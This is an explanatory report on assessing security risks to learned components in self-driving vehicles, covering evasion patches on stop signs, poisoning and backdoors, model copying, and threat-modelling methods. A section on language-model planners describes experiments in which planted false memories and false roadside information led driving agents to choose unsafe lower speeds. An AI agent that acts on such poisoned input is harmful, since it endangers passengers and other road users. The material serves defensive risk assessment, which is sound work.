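# Assessing Security Risks to Machine-Learning Components in Autonomous Vehicles

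## Learned components in self-driving vehicles and the purpose of a security risk assessment

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle driven by a computer system instead of a person. Much of that system is software that programmers write rule by rule. The rest consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the object detector that picks out pedestrians in a camera image. An attacker can cause errors in learned components, sometimes just by putting a sticker on a road sign. Manufacturers, operators and regulators use a security risk assessment to work out which of these attacks deserve a response.

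### From sensors to steering

Self-driving vehicles perceive their surroundings through sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes cameras, LiDAR (which times laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points), radar, and ultrasonic sensors for nearby objects. Manufacturers combine these sensors in very different ways. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units, and 6 radars, while Tesla uses 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR.

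*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes the layers of software that then process the sensor data. Localisation establishes the vehicle's position and heading relative to a digital map. Perception detects and interprets the surroundings, and prediction forecasts what other road users will do next. Planning uses the position, traffic rules and forecasts to produce a trajectory with target speeds. Control turns the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking.

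Self-driving vehicles rely mainly on learned models for perception and prediction. In localisation and planning, learned models are replacing older techniques such as graph search, while control still mainly uses conventional feedback controllers. Fernández Llorca and colleagues rate the role of AI as predominant in all these layers except control, where it is somewhat smaller. The layers run in sequence, so a false output from an early layer becomes an input to the later ones.

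Whether extra sensors catch such an error depends largely on where the system merges their data. Some designs combine raw measurements or extracted features, so a disturbance in the camera data can spread into the shared picture of the scene. Other designs make a separate decision from each sensor's data and then compare the decisions, which Gupta and Passerone consider easier to cross-check. For road signs there may be little to compare, because their overview of what each sensor is for lists sign recognition only under cameras.

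Engineers have traditionally built the layers as separate modules. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), this design simplifies debugging and lets a team replace one module independently of the others. The design is weakest at the interfaces between modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a perception module may score well on detection metrics that have little to do with good planning, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) notes that errors accumulate from one module to the next.

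End-to-end systems instead train the whole chain together, from raw sensor data to trajectory. Some use a single network, while others keep recognisable parts for perception and prediction and train them jointly towards the final driving behaviour. A newer variety, the vision-language-action model, joins a model of images and text to a part that outputs driving actions; *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys this approach. In a modular vehicle, an assessor can describe a fault by pointing to an intermediate output, such as the label "stop sign" with a confidence score. An end-to-end vehicle may never produce that label separately, and the assessor then has to describe the fault as a wrong trajectory.

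### Levels 3 and 4

The harm from a wrong output also depends on whether a person is still watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can drive at Level 1 on one stretch of a trip and at Level 3 on another.

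Up to Level 2, the driver watches the road and supervises the system. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as congested traffic on certain motorways, but a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them or the vehicle has evidently failed. At Level 4, as SAE International (2021) defines it, the system can also bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition" if something goes wrong, for instance by parking at the roadside, and nobody on board has to intervene. A Level 4 system still drives only within set limits, perhaps a single business district, while a Level 5 system has no such limits.

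Under these definitions, a Level 3 user must respond to requests to intervene, but misclassifying a stop sign does not itself trigger a request. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore removes most of the human protection against this error. Level 4 also removes the person who might have grabbed the wheel once the problem became obvious. Operators may employ remote assistants, who can, for example, tell a stationary vehicle that the object in its lane is an empty bag. In SAE International's examples, though, this help comes after the vehicle has stopped or reported a difficulty.

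### Four kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. Road signs are the usual driving example. For *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, researchers put a sticker on a stop sign, and a sign recognition system classified it as an "end of speed limit" sign. An attacker can also cause an error without touching the sign. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which the classifier then took for 80 km/h. These demonstrations establish that the weakness is real, but not how often such attacks would work in traffic or whether a wrong label would lead to a crash.

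Object detectors resist physical attacks better than plain image classifiers do, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). A detector examines many candidate regions of the image at different scales, so the attacker has to defeat it in several of them at once. The attacker's pattern must also work at different distances and angles, in different light, and despite the camera's limitations.

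A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the model learns a fault. Manufacturers often update their models with new data. According to the JRC brief, an attacker who compromised the link between vehicles and manufacturer could insert corrupted examples into the training set, and over-the-air updates could then spread the fault on a large scale. A backdoor is a fault of this kind that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A sign recogniser with a backdoor could pass every routine test and still misclassify any stop sign that carried one particular sticker. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input.

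In model copying, usually called model extraction, an attacker takes information out of the system instead of introducing a fault. For example, an attacker could obtain the computer from a scrapped taxi, feed its sign recogniser many images, record the outputs and train a second model to reproduce them. The manufacturer would lose a trade secret, and the attacker could privately test evasion attacks on the copy for use against any taxi that runs the same model.

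Training data can leak in a similar way. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a model's outputs, often its confidence scores, to work out whether a particular item was in the training set. An attack on a pedestrian detector trained on street recordings might reveal that a certain person was recorded outside a certain clinic. Reconstruction attacks go further and infer the content of the training data. Gupta and Passerone report that models hardened against evasion by adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered examples, are particularly prone to membership inference, so a manufacturer that defends against evasion may make its training data easier to expose.

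The attacks also need different kinds of access. Gupta and Passerone rank evasion among the easier attacks because a printed patch takes little capability and only a line of sight to the camera. Poisoning generally requires privileged access to the data or the training process. Copying and membership inference mostly rely on repeated queries, which an attacker may be able to send remotely, and their success depends on how much the model's interface reveals.

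### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters. The white-box assumption is strong, but NIST justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical.

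An attacker's knowledge of a model is distinct from their access to it. The JRC notes that attackers can deceive a vehicle's AI without knowing its inner design by getting into the vehicle's computer system and monitoring the outputs. This takes little knowledge but considerable access. An attacker with neither can develop the deception on a different model that they can fully inspect, then use it against the real target. NIST lists transferability, the property that makes this possible, among the established routes to black-box evasion. An assessor therefore cannot rule out an attack just because the manufacturer keeps its model secret.

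### A patch on a stop sign

Risk-rating methods are easier to compare when applied to the same case. In the example used here, someone fixes a printed patch to a stop sign at an urban junction to keep driverless taxis from recognising the sign. The taxis operate at Level 4 and carry passengers. Each taxi has a learned component that recognises signs from camera images and passes its result to the planner as a separate output.

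The attacker cannot open the vehicle, connect to it or read the recogniser's output, but can reach the sign and watch from the pavement whether taxis stop. The attacker must therefore do any white-box work on a substitute model.

We don't yet know whether the taxi also has a map that lists the sign. High-definition maps can include traffic signs among their static elements, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes such maps as a way to reduce the burden on perception. An up-to-date map would give the planner a second source for the obligation to stop, which might otherwise come only from the camera. Assessors often have to rate an attack before they have this kind of information, even though the rating can depend on it.

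### The vocabulary of risk

The definitions below follow NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a general information security manual, except for "asset", which comes from the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021).

| Term | Meaning | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something that has value or contributes to value | The sign recogniser, whose correct output the taxi needs |
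| Vulnerability | A weakness that a threat source could exploit | The recogniser's sensitivity to certain printed patterns |
| Threat | An event or circumstance that could cause harm through the system | Someone fixes a patch to the sign |
| Impact | The magnitude of the harm to expect | Injury or death, if the taxi enters the path of crossing traffic |
| Likelihood | The chance that the event occurs and results in harm, over a stated period | The chance that, within a year, someone places a patch and harm follows |
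| Risk | The extent of the danger, as a function of impact and likelihood | The two preceding entries taken together |

Likelihood is the difficult part of the assessment to estimate. The NIST guide splits it into the chance that somebody starts an attack and the chance that the attack then does harm. An assessor can use past records to estimate the chance that an accident occurs. For the chance that somebody starts a deliberate attack, the guide considers the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, but an assessor may know almost nothing about these for an unknown attacker who prints an adversarial pattern. ISO/SAE 21434 instead rates attack feasibility, which is how easily the attack can be carried out.

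The worst case normally sets an upper limit on the impact of a single, self-contained risk, but the NIST guide warns that the total harm can exceed this limit when the same risk materialises repeatedly. If a patch stays on the sign for a week, for example, every taxi that passes is exposed to it.

### What the assessment has to decide

A security risk assessment helps whoever is responsible for a risk decide whether to reduce, share, avoid or retain it. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, call these options mitigate, transfer, avoid and accept. The taxi company could reduce the risk by retraining the recogniser on altered signs. It could share the cost of a crash with an insurer, or avoid the risk by routing its taxis away from junctions where a stop sign is the only control. It could also retain the risk if it judged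 it small enough to tolerate.

None of these choices is final. Attackers respond to safeguards by changing their target, timing or method, which the NIST guide calls threat shifting. If the company inspects one sign every morning, for example, an attacker may move the patch to the next junction. According to the guide, any assessment is also valid only for a limited time, because systems and threats change. If a taxi's models change with each software update, its assessors have good reason to repeat the assessment.

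Assessors can express risk in words or in numbers. A qualitative assessment rates it on ordered categories such as low, moderate and high. Decision makers can easily understand the result, but there are few categories, so many different risks get the same label, and two experts can reach quite different ratings unless each category is clearly defined. A quantitative assessment uses measured quantities, probabilities or expected losses, and lets a company weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. It also takes more expert time, and the NIST guide cautions that it loses much of its rigour when subjective judgements are hidden in the figures. Semi-quantitative methods fall between the two and use bins or numbered scales.

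A standards-based assessment is defined by its procedure. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the assessor follows a set series of activities, from identifying assets to deciding how to treat the risks, and may give ratings in words or numbers. Xie and Wang write that assessors usually determine the risk with either a risk matrix or quantitative analysis. Their own method combines numbers and words by adding up points for the difficulty of an attack and then converting the total into a verbal rating between "very low" and "high".

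## How threats to learned components are identified

An assessor can rate only the threats that someone has identified, so the rating methods all depend on first listing the ways an attacker could compromise a learned component. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* that ISO/SAE 21434 sets out the order of this work but leaves the choice of technique open.

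### From a drawing to threat scenarios

The assessor starts by drawing the "item", the standard's word for the component or components that carry out one function of the vehicle. The drawing shows the parts, the data flowing between them and a boundary around them. In the headlamp system that Marques and colleagues use as an example, an attacker can get in through the Bluetooth, cellular and diagnostic connections outside the boundary, so the drawing has to include these too.

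A system diagram used to identify threats to a learned component also has to show how the component is trained and updated. For example, the behaviour of a self-driving taxi's sign recogniser depends on street recordings, the people who labelled them, the computers that trained the model, and the server that sends new versions to the fleet. If taxis send difficult images back for the next round of training, the diagram should show that loop. If the planner consults a map that lists stop signs, the diagram should also include the map and its supplier.

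The next step is to list the assets. Gupta and Passerone group the assets of a vehicle's vision system into inputs, data, models, outputs and interfaces. For the sign recogniser, data collection yields recordings and labels, and training yields the model's weights. In deployment, the assets are the camera images, the running model and the result sent to the planner. Updating adds the new model file and the keys used to verify where it came from.

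The assessor then names the security properties each asset needs. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the asset, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that it is there when needed. Labels mainly need integrity. Weights also need confidentiality, because they are worth stealing. The result sent to the planner needs integrity and availability, since a correct result is useless if it arrives after the taxi has entered the junction.

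Finally, the assessor asks what harm would follow if an asset lost its property, and what could cause the loss. The answers are the damage scenario and the threat scenario. For the patch they could read:

- **Damage scenario:** The taxi enters the junction without stopping and hits a crossing vehicle.
- **Threat scenario:** A printed patch on the stop sign compromises the integrity of the camera input, so the recogniser fails to report the sign.

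The last step is to identify the attack path, which Marques and colleagues define as a set of deliberate actions that realise a threat scenario. An assessor can work down from the threat scenario or up from a known weakness in an asset.

### Data, model and input

Gupta and Passerone reduce their five asset classes to three attack surfaces: data, models and inputs. They started with sixteen points where attackers can interfere with a biometric system, such as a fingerprint reader, and matched them to the parts of a vehicle's vision system. Each point concerned one of the three surfaces.

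Gupta and Passerone then place eight kinds of attack on these surfaces. Poisoning and data theft target the data surface. Model extraction, membership inference, tampering with the model's parameters or structure ("logic corruption"), and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signs such as timing or power use, target the model surface. Evasion targets the input surface, as does a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts and changes data passing between components. Among the attacks on models, they consider logic corruption the most direct danger to safety because it can change the model's decisions on demand.

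The three surfaces make a good checklist for a first pass, but the boundaries between them are unclear. Poisoned data produces a faulty model, and backdoors appear in the survey under both poisoning and logic corruption. An attacker who changes the recogniser's result on its way to the planner counts as attacking an input, although the recogniser's own input was genuine. It is also unclear which security properties some attacks affect. Gupta and Passerone's table lists poisoning as affecting integrity but not availability, while their text describes "availability attacks" that poison the data to make a model worse overall. Two careful assessors could classify the same threat differently, so it is safer to write out the whole scenario than to rely on its label.

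### STRIDE and attack trees

STRIDE is a list of six threat categories that Microsoft proposed for computer systems. Threats in each category violate one security property. For each part of the system shown in the drawing, an assessor asks whether each of the six kinds of threat could occur.

| Category | Property violated | Example for the sign recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A computer poses as the manufacturer's update server |
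| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes labels in the training set |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A contractor denies changing the labels, and no log settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider obtains the model's weights |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of false detections occupies the recogniser |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An entertainment app gains the right to change driving software |

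Going through all six threat categories helps identify problems that are easy to miss. The repudiation row, for example, covers whether the labelling team keeps logs, which few people worried about stickers on road signs would think to check.

STRIDE is less helpful with the patch. Its definition of tampering covers modifying something "on disk, network, memory, or elsewhere", and "elsewhere" can include a street sign. But the sign is outside the vehicle, so a diagram that shows only computers and cables won't prompt an assessor to consider it. STRIDE also gives only the category of a threat. "Tampering with the camera input" could mean a patch, a beam of light or malicious software, which require very different skills and access. STRIDE doesn't rank threats either, so some assessors use a scoring scheme called DREAD to do that.

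An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal into ways of reaching it, then breaks each of those into steps. Some branches are alternatives, while others are conditions that the attacker must meet together.

At the junction, the attacker's goal could be to keep the taxi from stopping. The attacker could alter the sign, change the recogniser's result inside the vehicle, or change the model through its data or an update. For the patch branch, the attacker needs a substitute model and a pattern that deceives it. The pattern must also work on the taxi's own recogniser, and someone must fix it to the sign. If the planner has a map that lists the sign, the attacker must also defeat the map.

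An attack tree covers only the goals at its root. A tree about whether the taxi stops therefore leaves out a competitor who wants to copy the model, and that threat needs a separate tree. A basic tree also treats each step as either succeeding or failing, so it has no obvious way to represent a patch that deceives the recogniser in some camera frames but not in others.

### Catalogues of known attacks

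Assessors can draw some branches from CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), a general catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. *CAPEC List Version 3.9* contains 559 attack patterns. An entry can describe an attack's steps, the skill it requires, its typical severity and its likelihood. The catalogue changes slowly, and MITRE added only four patterns between versions 3.8 and 3.9.

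ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, is growing much faster. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counts 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for the November 2025 version. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates monthly. An assessment that relies on ATLAS should therefore record the version used.

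ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique graded "feasible" is known to have worked in a research or academic setting, so the grade helps an assessor separate laboratory results from attacks seen elsewhere. The patch clearly matches the entry on physical countermeasures. That entry, reproduced by the threat-sharing project MISP, lists "adversarial patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts" among the things an attacker may make or buy.

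The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks on predictive models, such as the sign recogniser, into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It adds misuse for generative models. An assessor can use these classes to check that a list of threats has no large gap, then turn to ATLAS for particular techniques.

Catalogues contain only what someone has already found and reported. None of these three is specific to vehicles, unlike the threat list in UN Regulation 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. ATLAS's recent growth has been in language models and AI agents, and the sixteen organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank include banks, security firms and a hospital group but no carmaker. The lack of an entry for an attack on a road sign or a LiDAR unit therefore does not show that the attack is impossible.

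### Joining STRIDE to CAPEC

Marques and colleagues combine two of these aids, STRIDE and CAPEC, so that an assessor can get from a broad threat category to documented attacks. Their database contains CAPEC's attack patterns and an existing mapping of each pattern to one or more STRIDE categories. The assessor chooses a category, looks for patterns that fit the technology, and builds an attack tree from the steps listed in their entries. The risk value comes from CAPEC's own ratings.

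Their case study takes two threats to a headlamp from the examples in ISO/SAE 21434. In one, a forged signal switches off the lamp at night and the car hits a tree. In the other, a flood of messages leaves the headlamp stuck on low beam. For the forged signal, they selected a CAPEC pattern that weakens Bluetooth encryption, and for the flood, one that overloads a Bluetooth connection. Their method gave the threats risk values of 3 and 2, compared with 4 and 2 in the standard's example.

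Marques and colleagues attribute the difference to how they calculate feasibility, and suggest that the lower figure may be more realistic. However, their risk matrix suggests that the difference comes from the impact ratings. The standard's example rates the impact of the crash as "severe", the highest level, whereas CAPEC rates the typical severity of the Bluetooth attack as "high", the second-highest of five levels. With the top severity level and the same feasibility, their matrix also yields 4. CAPEC rates severity for a typical system, so its rating does not account for the danger of losing the headlamps while driving at night.

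The agreement on the other threat, the flood, is also doubtful. Marques and colleagues rate feasibility by adding points for an attack's likelihood and for the skill it requires. A higher total means higher feasibility, so an attack that demands more skill is rated as more feasible. If low skill earned the most points instead, the flood's risk value would rise from 2 to 3 and no longer match the standard.

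The method still looks useful for finding attacks, which is what this stage requires. I would not adopt its risk values without checking them. Neither attack in the case study targets a learned model, so we don't yet know how well the method finds evasion or poisoning attacks.

### Scenario workshops and the 2021 scenarios

In a scenario workshop, people who know different parts of a system work out together how an attack could unfold, from the attacker's preparation to the harm. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, published in 2021 by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) and the Joint Research Centre, contains five scenarios of this kind, which Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote themselves. The scenarios cover altered signs and road markings, an intruder between perception and planning, poisoned stop-sign data, a rogue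 model update sent from hacked servers, and jammed or falsified signals.

The poisoning story shows how this format can reveal a fault in the way the parts work together. An attacker displays a sign that looks like a stop sign but reads "SHOP". Vehicles stop and report an anomaly, and a human reviewer correctly marks the sign as one to ignore. After enough repetitions, the manufacturer trains the model to ignore such signs, and the attacker can then make real stop signs look like the false one. The reviewer made no mistake and nobody broke into a computer. An assessor who applied STRIDE to one part at a time could easily miss this fault.

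Dede and colleagues tested a sign recogniser they had trained on German road scenes. In one attack, they slightly altered the whole image, and the recogniser detected more than 100 signs where there were two. In another, a sticker-like change made it classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". They made both changes to digital images, so the experiment does not show whether a real sticker would work.

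The scenarios are now a historical starting point. They cover integrity and availability but not model copying or membership inference, and researchers have since found new ways to alter a sign. Gupta and Passerone describe patches by Tsuruoka and colleagues that take effect only when headlights shine on them at night, so a taxi company that inspected its signs every morning could miss them. Workshops, like these scenarios, are limited by what the participants know at the time. Dede and colleagues recommend that automotive, machine-learning and cybersecurity experts develop these systems together, and the same mix makes sense for a workshop.

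### The threat list for the sign recogniser

Together, the steps and aids give the following list for the driverless taxi.

| Threat | Stage | Property lost | STRIDE category | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset: someone adds stop signs with a trigger and a false label | Data collection or training | Integrity of the data | Tampering | Taxis miss any stop sign that carries the trigger |
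| Tampered model update: an intruder replaces the new model file | Updating | Integrity of the model | Tampering, often after spoofing or elevation of privilege | The whole fleet receives a faulty recogniser |
| Printed patch on the stop sign | Deployment | Integrity of the input | Tampering | Passing taxis fail to stop at this junction |
| Altered result between recogniser and planner | Deployment | Integrity of the output | Tampering | The planner never learns of the sign |
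| Flood of false detections | Deployment | Availability of the recogniser | Denial of service | The taxi reacts late or ignores real signs |
| Copied model | Deployment | Confidentiality of the model | Information disclosure | The manufacturer loses a trade secret, and patches become easier to design |

Four of the six threats are tampering, so the STRIDE category does little to distinguish them. They differ much more in how far their harm could spread. Dede and colleagues rate the potential spread as low for an altered sign, because it affects only the cars that pass it. They rate it as medium for poisoned data and high for a rogue update.

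### An armchair in the road

A hard case tests whether the list is complete. Suppose an ordinary armchair stands in the taxi's lane. Nobody has painted it or attached a pattern to it, but the training data contained no armchairs on roads, and the object detector classifies the armchair as harmless.

If someone put the armchair there because they knew the taxis would misjudge it, this is an attack, since an attack path consists of deliberate actions. An armchair that fell off a lorry causes an ordinary failure to generalise, even though the camera images and the model's error could be identical. Dede and colleagues also distinguish intentional from unintentional threats, and count situations outside the training data as unintentional. They add that the same technical problems underlie both, so a better detector would help with either.

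Gupta and Passerone likewise treat weather, lighting and occlusion as conditions that can strengthen or hide an attack, not as attacks themselves. They use a general-purpose image classifier and one picture of a car to illustrate how easily a model can be confused. The classifier labelled the scene a "geyser" when they added simulated snow, and labelled the car a "planetarium" when they added sun flare. It was not built for driving, so these mistakes don't indicate the error rate of an autonomous taxi. The distinction between conditions and attacks is also hard to apply consistently. Their table lists gradual model drift as a mechanism of logic corruption, although their text calls it non-adversarial.

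The procedure described above can miss the armchair threat. The camera image is accurate, so the input's integrity is intact and none of the six STRIDE categories clearly applies. ATLAS comes closest to covering it, because its entry on physical countermeasures mentions decoys. An assessor is more likely to find the threat by starting from the damage, in this case a taxi hitting an object it has misjudged, and asking who could arrange it.

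The armchair therefore belongs in both the safety analysis and the threat list. The two entries need different ratings because furniture falls off lorries at random, but an attacker can deliberately place it on a blind bend and do so repeatedly.

### What language-model planners add

Using a language model to help plan the drive adds further threats. In *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, Eslami and Yu (2025) examine a design with two AI agents. A personal agent interprets what the passenger wants and remembers preferences, and a driving strategy agent proposes manoeuvres and speeds. Fixed rules then check each proposal against physical and legal limits. Eslami and Yu assess this design against fifteen risks that OWASP, a software security organisation, has listed for AI agents.

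Many of these risks concern assets the sign recogniser does not have. An attacker can plant false entries in an agent's memory, misuse the external tools it calls, or forge messages between agents. Eslami and Yu tested the language model Llama 3.1 with a false memory that the vehicle should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal problems. Across eight driving situations, the target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, and the rule check accepted all the lower speeds.

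They also fed the driving strategy agent false roadside information about lower speed limits. The agent's target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h on one fast road and from 45 to 9 km/h in a residential area. Eslami and Yu regard these speeds as physically safe, which is why they passed the check. But a car doing 36 km/h among others doing 90 is a hazard, so the threat list should include the check itself. The tests began with the false entry or message already in place, so they don't measure how hard it would be to plant one.

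Eslami and Yu also score each risk from 4 to 16 by adding up four ratings. The score for memory poisoning rises from 4 in a manually driven car with a simple agent to 15 in an autonomous one with a highly capable agent. The score for overwhelming the human with requests drops from 8 to 7 when a car with a highly capable agent becomes autonomous, which contradicts their conclusion that autonomy amplifies every threat. The drop is plausible, since the human has less to decide.

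Older threats can also affect more parts of such a vehicle's system. In one attack chain that Eslami and Yu describe, a manipulated road sign produces a false but coherent summary of the scene, and the agents then reason from it. If the driverless taxi had a planner of this kind, the assessor would have to trace the patch's effects beyond the missing label to the summary and any memory that the agents keep of the junction. A false memory could still affect the taxi's driving after someone cleaned the sign.

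## The case for expert judgement

The six threats to the sign recogniser still need to be ranked by priority. The simplest method is a qualitative assessment, in which people who know the system give each threat one rating in words for the harm and another for how easily or how probably an attacker could cause it.

### Rating attacks that nobody has recorded

A taxi company has to decide how to protect its vehicles before they carry passengers, when it has no record of attacks on them. Other companies' experience does not help much. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment for the European Union, found no recorded attack aimed directly at a vehicle's onboard AI, so a method that needs past frequencies cannot rate the threat. But experts know who can reach a stop sign, what researchers have achieved in tests, and what may happen if a taxi doesn't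 stop. They can use that knowledge to rate the threat now instead of leaving it unrated until somebody gets hurt.

Expert ratings also let analysts compare very different threats. Researchers can measure how often an adversarial patch deceives a recogniser, but they can't run a similar trial on a government that pressures a carmaker to hide a software fault. The loss of a trade secret and a collision aren't measured in the same units either. Experts can rate all of these threats "high" or "medium". The comparison is rough, but anyone who divides one security budget among such threats has to make it anyway, and it is better to make it openly.

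Readers can challenge a rating when the experts give their reasons in writing. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rated nine threats to a camera-based perception system in a vehicle at Level 3 or above, and briefly explained their ratings.

| Threat | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the model see an empty road | High: potential crash | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |
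| An object unlike anything in the training data makes the model fail | High: crash hazard | Medium: rare input | High |
| Fast-changing scenes, such as flickering lights, slow perception down | Medium: late response | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
| Perception results reach the planner late | Medium: delay risk | Low: internal issue | Low |

The unfamiliar object could be the armchair in the taxi's lane. In that case the attacker chooses the object, so "rare input" is a poor reason to consider the attack difficult. An assessor who accepts this objection would raise the feasibility rating to high.

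Pavlitska and colleagues also rate the feasibility of poisoning the training data as high, citing "easy injection", whereas Gupta and Passerone consider that poisoning generally requires privileged access. Because the table gives a reason as well as a rating, a manufacturer can settle the point for its own taxis by checking who can add pictures to the training set.

Finally, expert rating takes little work to repeat, which matters when each software update may change the model. Three people produced these nine ratings without running an experiment. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the image-processing pipeline of vehicle cameras, rates 35 attack papers by impact and feasibility. It comes with an online tool that other researchers can use to retrace the existing ratings and rate new attacks. When someone invents a new kind of patch, an assessor can rate it without redoing the other ratings.

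Expert judgement needs few resources, but Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their levels rest on their own judgement, without incident data or a check by several experts. Other experts might well rate the same threats differently.

### What 170 papers cover, and what they miss

The same approach can cover a whole field of research. In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers on the security of AI in vehicles, for functions from perception to control. The attacks include adversarial examples (the altered inputs used for evasion), backdoors, privacy breaches and model copying. To judge what these attacks mean in practice, they introduced two qualitative measures, the exposure and the severity of a potential attack.

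Pavlitska and colleagues say the review applies both measures to attacks on various driving tasks but is not a complete threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the procedure in ISO/SAE 21434. A complete TARA requires a particular vehicle, with its own assets, attack paths and risk treatment decisions. Such a review is more useful earlier, when a manufacturer wants to know which families of attack to examine in its own design.

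Grosse and Alahi found the research uneven. They call for more realistic security evaluations and a better balance across sensors, learning paradigms, assumptions about the attacker and types of attack. They also want more work on attacks during training, transferability, whole systems and effective defences. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review of 21 papers, similarly reports that attacks on image processing and perception are the most common, and that the attacks are mostly carried out in simulation.

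These gaps affect the ratings. An expert who rates an evasion attack on a camera has many papers to draw on, while one who rates a poisoned route planner has few. Both may write "medium", but the first may be summarising mixed results and the second may simply be cautious. Assessors may also mistake a lack of papers for a lack of risk.

The gap in research on transferability matters most for the patch at the junction. The attack succeeds only if a pattern developed on a substitute model also works on the taxi's own recogniser, and Grosse and Alahi consider this kind of transfer under-researched.

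### From the laboratory to the road

An assessor can deal with uneven evidence by recording how close each attack has come to real traffic. Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose four levels of "concreteness" for this. They also based their wider analysis on expert opinion, starting with a workshop of 21 academics from different disciplines.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The weakness exists in an algorithm that vehicles use, but on a task unrelated to driving | Attack on face detection |
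| II | The weakness exists on a driving task | Graffiti makes a model misclassify a traffic sign |
| III | Experiments also show it in a vehicle or similar testbed | A backdoor causes wrong lane detection on a small test vehicle |
| IV | Someone has reported a vulnerability that affects a vehicle on the road | A Tesla crashes into a truck, probably without any attacker |

Most of the attacks that Fernández Llorca and colleagues place on this scale are at level II. Of the six poisoning and backdoor attacks they selected, all but the lane-detection backdoor are at level II. Among evasion attacks, altered traffic signs appear once at level II and once at level III. Attacks on a LiDAR unit, a planner's motion data and an end-to-end driving model are all at level II. The only entries that reach level IV are incidents they consider benign or probably benign.

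Those incidents show that the fourth level is ambiguous. The group first describes it as a vulnerability "exploited in practice", but the formal definition requires only a reported vulnerability in a vehicle on the road. The Tesla crash meets only the formal definition. The stricter first description is more useful for a security assessment because it separates attacks from ordinary failures.

Concreteness measures evidence, so an assessor should not read it as a measure of danger. An attack may remain at level II only because nobody had a car to test it on. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also point out that a weakness can first appear at level III or IV without anyone having demonstrated it at a lower level.

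Most backdoors are at level II, yet the group regards them as more severe than ordinary poisoning. Ordinary poisoning makes a model perform noticeably worse, so the model is unlikely to reach production, whereas a model with a backdoor can pass routine tests. An assessor who treated a low level as a low risk would rank the backdoor below the altered sign because of what researchers happened to test. It is safer to record the level in a separate column beside the risk rating.

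### Fourteen top risks out of 107

Governments also use expert ratings for policy. The NIS Cooperation Group, which consists of the EU member states, the European Commission and ENISA, assessed connected and automated vehicles in a document dated 30 January 2026. The assessment covers cars, vans, lorries and buses and their supply chains, and concentrates on malicious acts. The Commission released it on 13 February as a download with its *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026).

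The assessment had three phases. In the first, member states asked national experts from various sectors to identify the most relevant risks. In the second, the same experts assigned each risk an impact category and a likelihood category and gave their reasons. In the third, delegates held a workshop and extensive follow-up discussions, from which they drew conclusions and recommendations. The Group based this method on its earlier assessments of 5G networks and of the telecommunications and electricity sectors.

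The experts identified 107 risks. Fourteen of them received ratings of "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood, the highest combination that any risk received, and these became the top risks. The Group describes that combination as the point at which coordinated action might be necessary and nobody can dismiss the risk as too unlikely. Because the fourteen risks tie, the Group presents them in no particular order.

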